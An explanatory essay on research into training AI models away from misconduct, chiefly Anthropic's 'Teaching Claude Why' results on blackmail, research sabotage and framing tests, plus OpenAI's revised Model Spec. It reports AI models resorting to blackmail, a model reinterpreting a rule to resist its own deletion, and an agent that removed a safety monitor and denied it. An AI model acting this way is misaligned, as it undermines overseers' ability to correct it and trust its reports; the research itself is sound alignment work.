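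In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of training this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025. Before this training, the model misbehaved 22 per cent of the time across three tests designed to elicit blackmail, research sabotage or framing someone for a crime.

The researchers first tried plain examples. They used Claude to generate tens of thousands of scenarios similar to the tests, then trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which it behaved well. This lowered the rate to 15 per cent, a surprisingly small effect for so much training data that closely matched the tests.

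They then generated responses again, adding an instruction that encouraged the model to think carefully about its role and to oppose deception. They removed this instruction before training on the responses. The model behaved well in both sets, but in the new one it more often discussed the ethics of the situation and explained its choice.

| Material added in training | Tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
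|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar scenarios | about 30 million | 15% |
| Good behaviour with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Good behaviour with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the collection in the last row, a person, rather than the model, could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight. The person describes the situation, and the model gives thoughtful advice. Training on this collection worked as well as training on the largest set of matched scenarios, with about one twenty-eighth of the text. The resulting model also behaved better than the others in a broader automated check for misconduct.

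Direct training on scenarios like the tests carried over less well to other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later model trained on such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail on familiar tests. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had received the newer kind of training.

Using preferences gave the worst result in this comparison. When Kutasov and colleagues selected plain examples with the scoring model from Claude's ordinary preference training, the result was worse than the 15 per cent they got by only removing bad behaviour. They think the scoring model was poor at recognising good behaviour in these situations. It may have learned from few ratings of similar cases, so the result doesn't show that preferences are a bad way to teach values.

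### Reasons or better answers?

The responses with reasons may also have been better in other respects, so the reasons may not have caused the result, though Kutasov and colleagues are inclined to think they did.

Claude drafted and improved each dilemma in the advice collection, wrote a response, and then rewrote the response to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out the character and values the company wants Claude to have. Training on the responses from before this rewriting gave a misbehaviour rate of 19 per cent, hardly better than no training. Those responses also gave ethical advice, and Claude had written them under an instruction to follow the constitution, so discussing ethics was evidently not enough to reduce misbehaviour much. The rewriting may have improved the reasoning, changed the advice itself, or made the tone more consistent, and the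 experiment doesn't separate these effects.

A cleaner test would keep the advice fixed and vary only the explanation. One set of responses would give the real reason, another an irrelevant reason of the same length, and a third no reason. If only the first set helped in new situations, the benefit would have to come from the content of the reasons.

Most of these experiments also used supervised fine-tuning, so the model learned to write reasons by copying them. In that sense, the results favour imitation. They suggest that plain examples failed because they left out a thoughtful person's reasons, the most useful part of what that person does, and that demonstrations can include them. The equivalent in music would be training a model on a pianist's playing together with her explanation of each choice, but no collection described so far provides both.

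A model that copies reasons might learn only to recite them. Kutasov and colleagues checked for this in models they had trained on documents about the constitution. Models that recalled the constitution better also gave answers closer to it when asked open questions about values, and were less likely to blackmail, which is some evidence that they used what they had learned. However, the models' answers differed depending on whether they were asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think, so they did not fully treat the described character as their own.

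In a related experiment, the researchers trained models on such documents and on stories about AI systems behaving well. The stories described the characters' thoughts as well as their actions. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvements from training on the constitution also lasted through later reinforcement learning, which matters because developers do a lot of it.

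The main limitation is that Anthropic tested its own methods on its own models, with a finite set of scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behaviour that their tests miss, and don't fully understand why some of the methods work.

### Rules and the values behind them

Another group of researchers trained models on documents that explained a set of written guidelines, and varied what the guidelines contained. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, guidelines that explained the values behind the rules carried over to new situations better than rules alone. The documents had to explain that a behaviour followed from a value, because merely mentioning the two together had too little effect.

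Models trained only on rules sometimes reinterpreted them to justify harmful behaviour. In one case, a model treated its own deletion as the kind of irreversible action a rule was meant to prevent. Someone who knew the rule's purpose would be less likely to make that mistake, or at least find it harder to defend.

The Decoder also reports that concrete guidance worked better than general principles. A principle such as "behave well" gives a model little information about what to do, and examples show what the principle means in practice. Kutasov and colleagues similarly found that combining principles with demonstrations worked best.

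OpenAI has moved in the same direction with its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026, it reorganised the document around five values: being faithful to what people intend, minimising harm, being honest and transparent, supporting people's agency, and showing care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the change was made because models increasingly meet situations that their instructions don't cover, and need to understand people's intentions and values to "exercise good judgment" there. This is much the same ability as a pianist's evaluative judgment.

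If people reward answers they enjoy, a likely side effect of preference training is that the model learns to flatter them. The new Spec therefore also tells the model not to take someone's side merely to please them, although a user can explicitly ask for a particular point of view.

Writing values down doesn't train a model to follow them. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that OpenAI has been exploring new training methods to help its models learn the values in its Model Spec, and plans to share the results later. So far, it has not published evidence of how well these methods work. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully reflect the document. A week earlier, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied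 doing so.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the Model Spec solid overall but criticises many of its new examples as overdetermined, meaning that several considerations lead to the same answer. Such examples can't teach a model what to do in hard cases. If honesty, kindness and the user's instructions all favour one reply, a model could learn to give it by following any of the three, and the example would not show which should take priority when they conflict.
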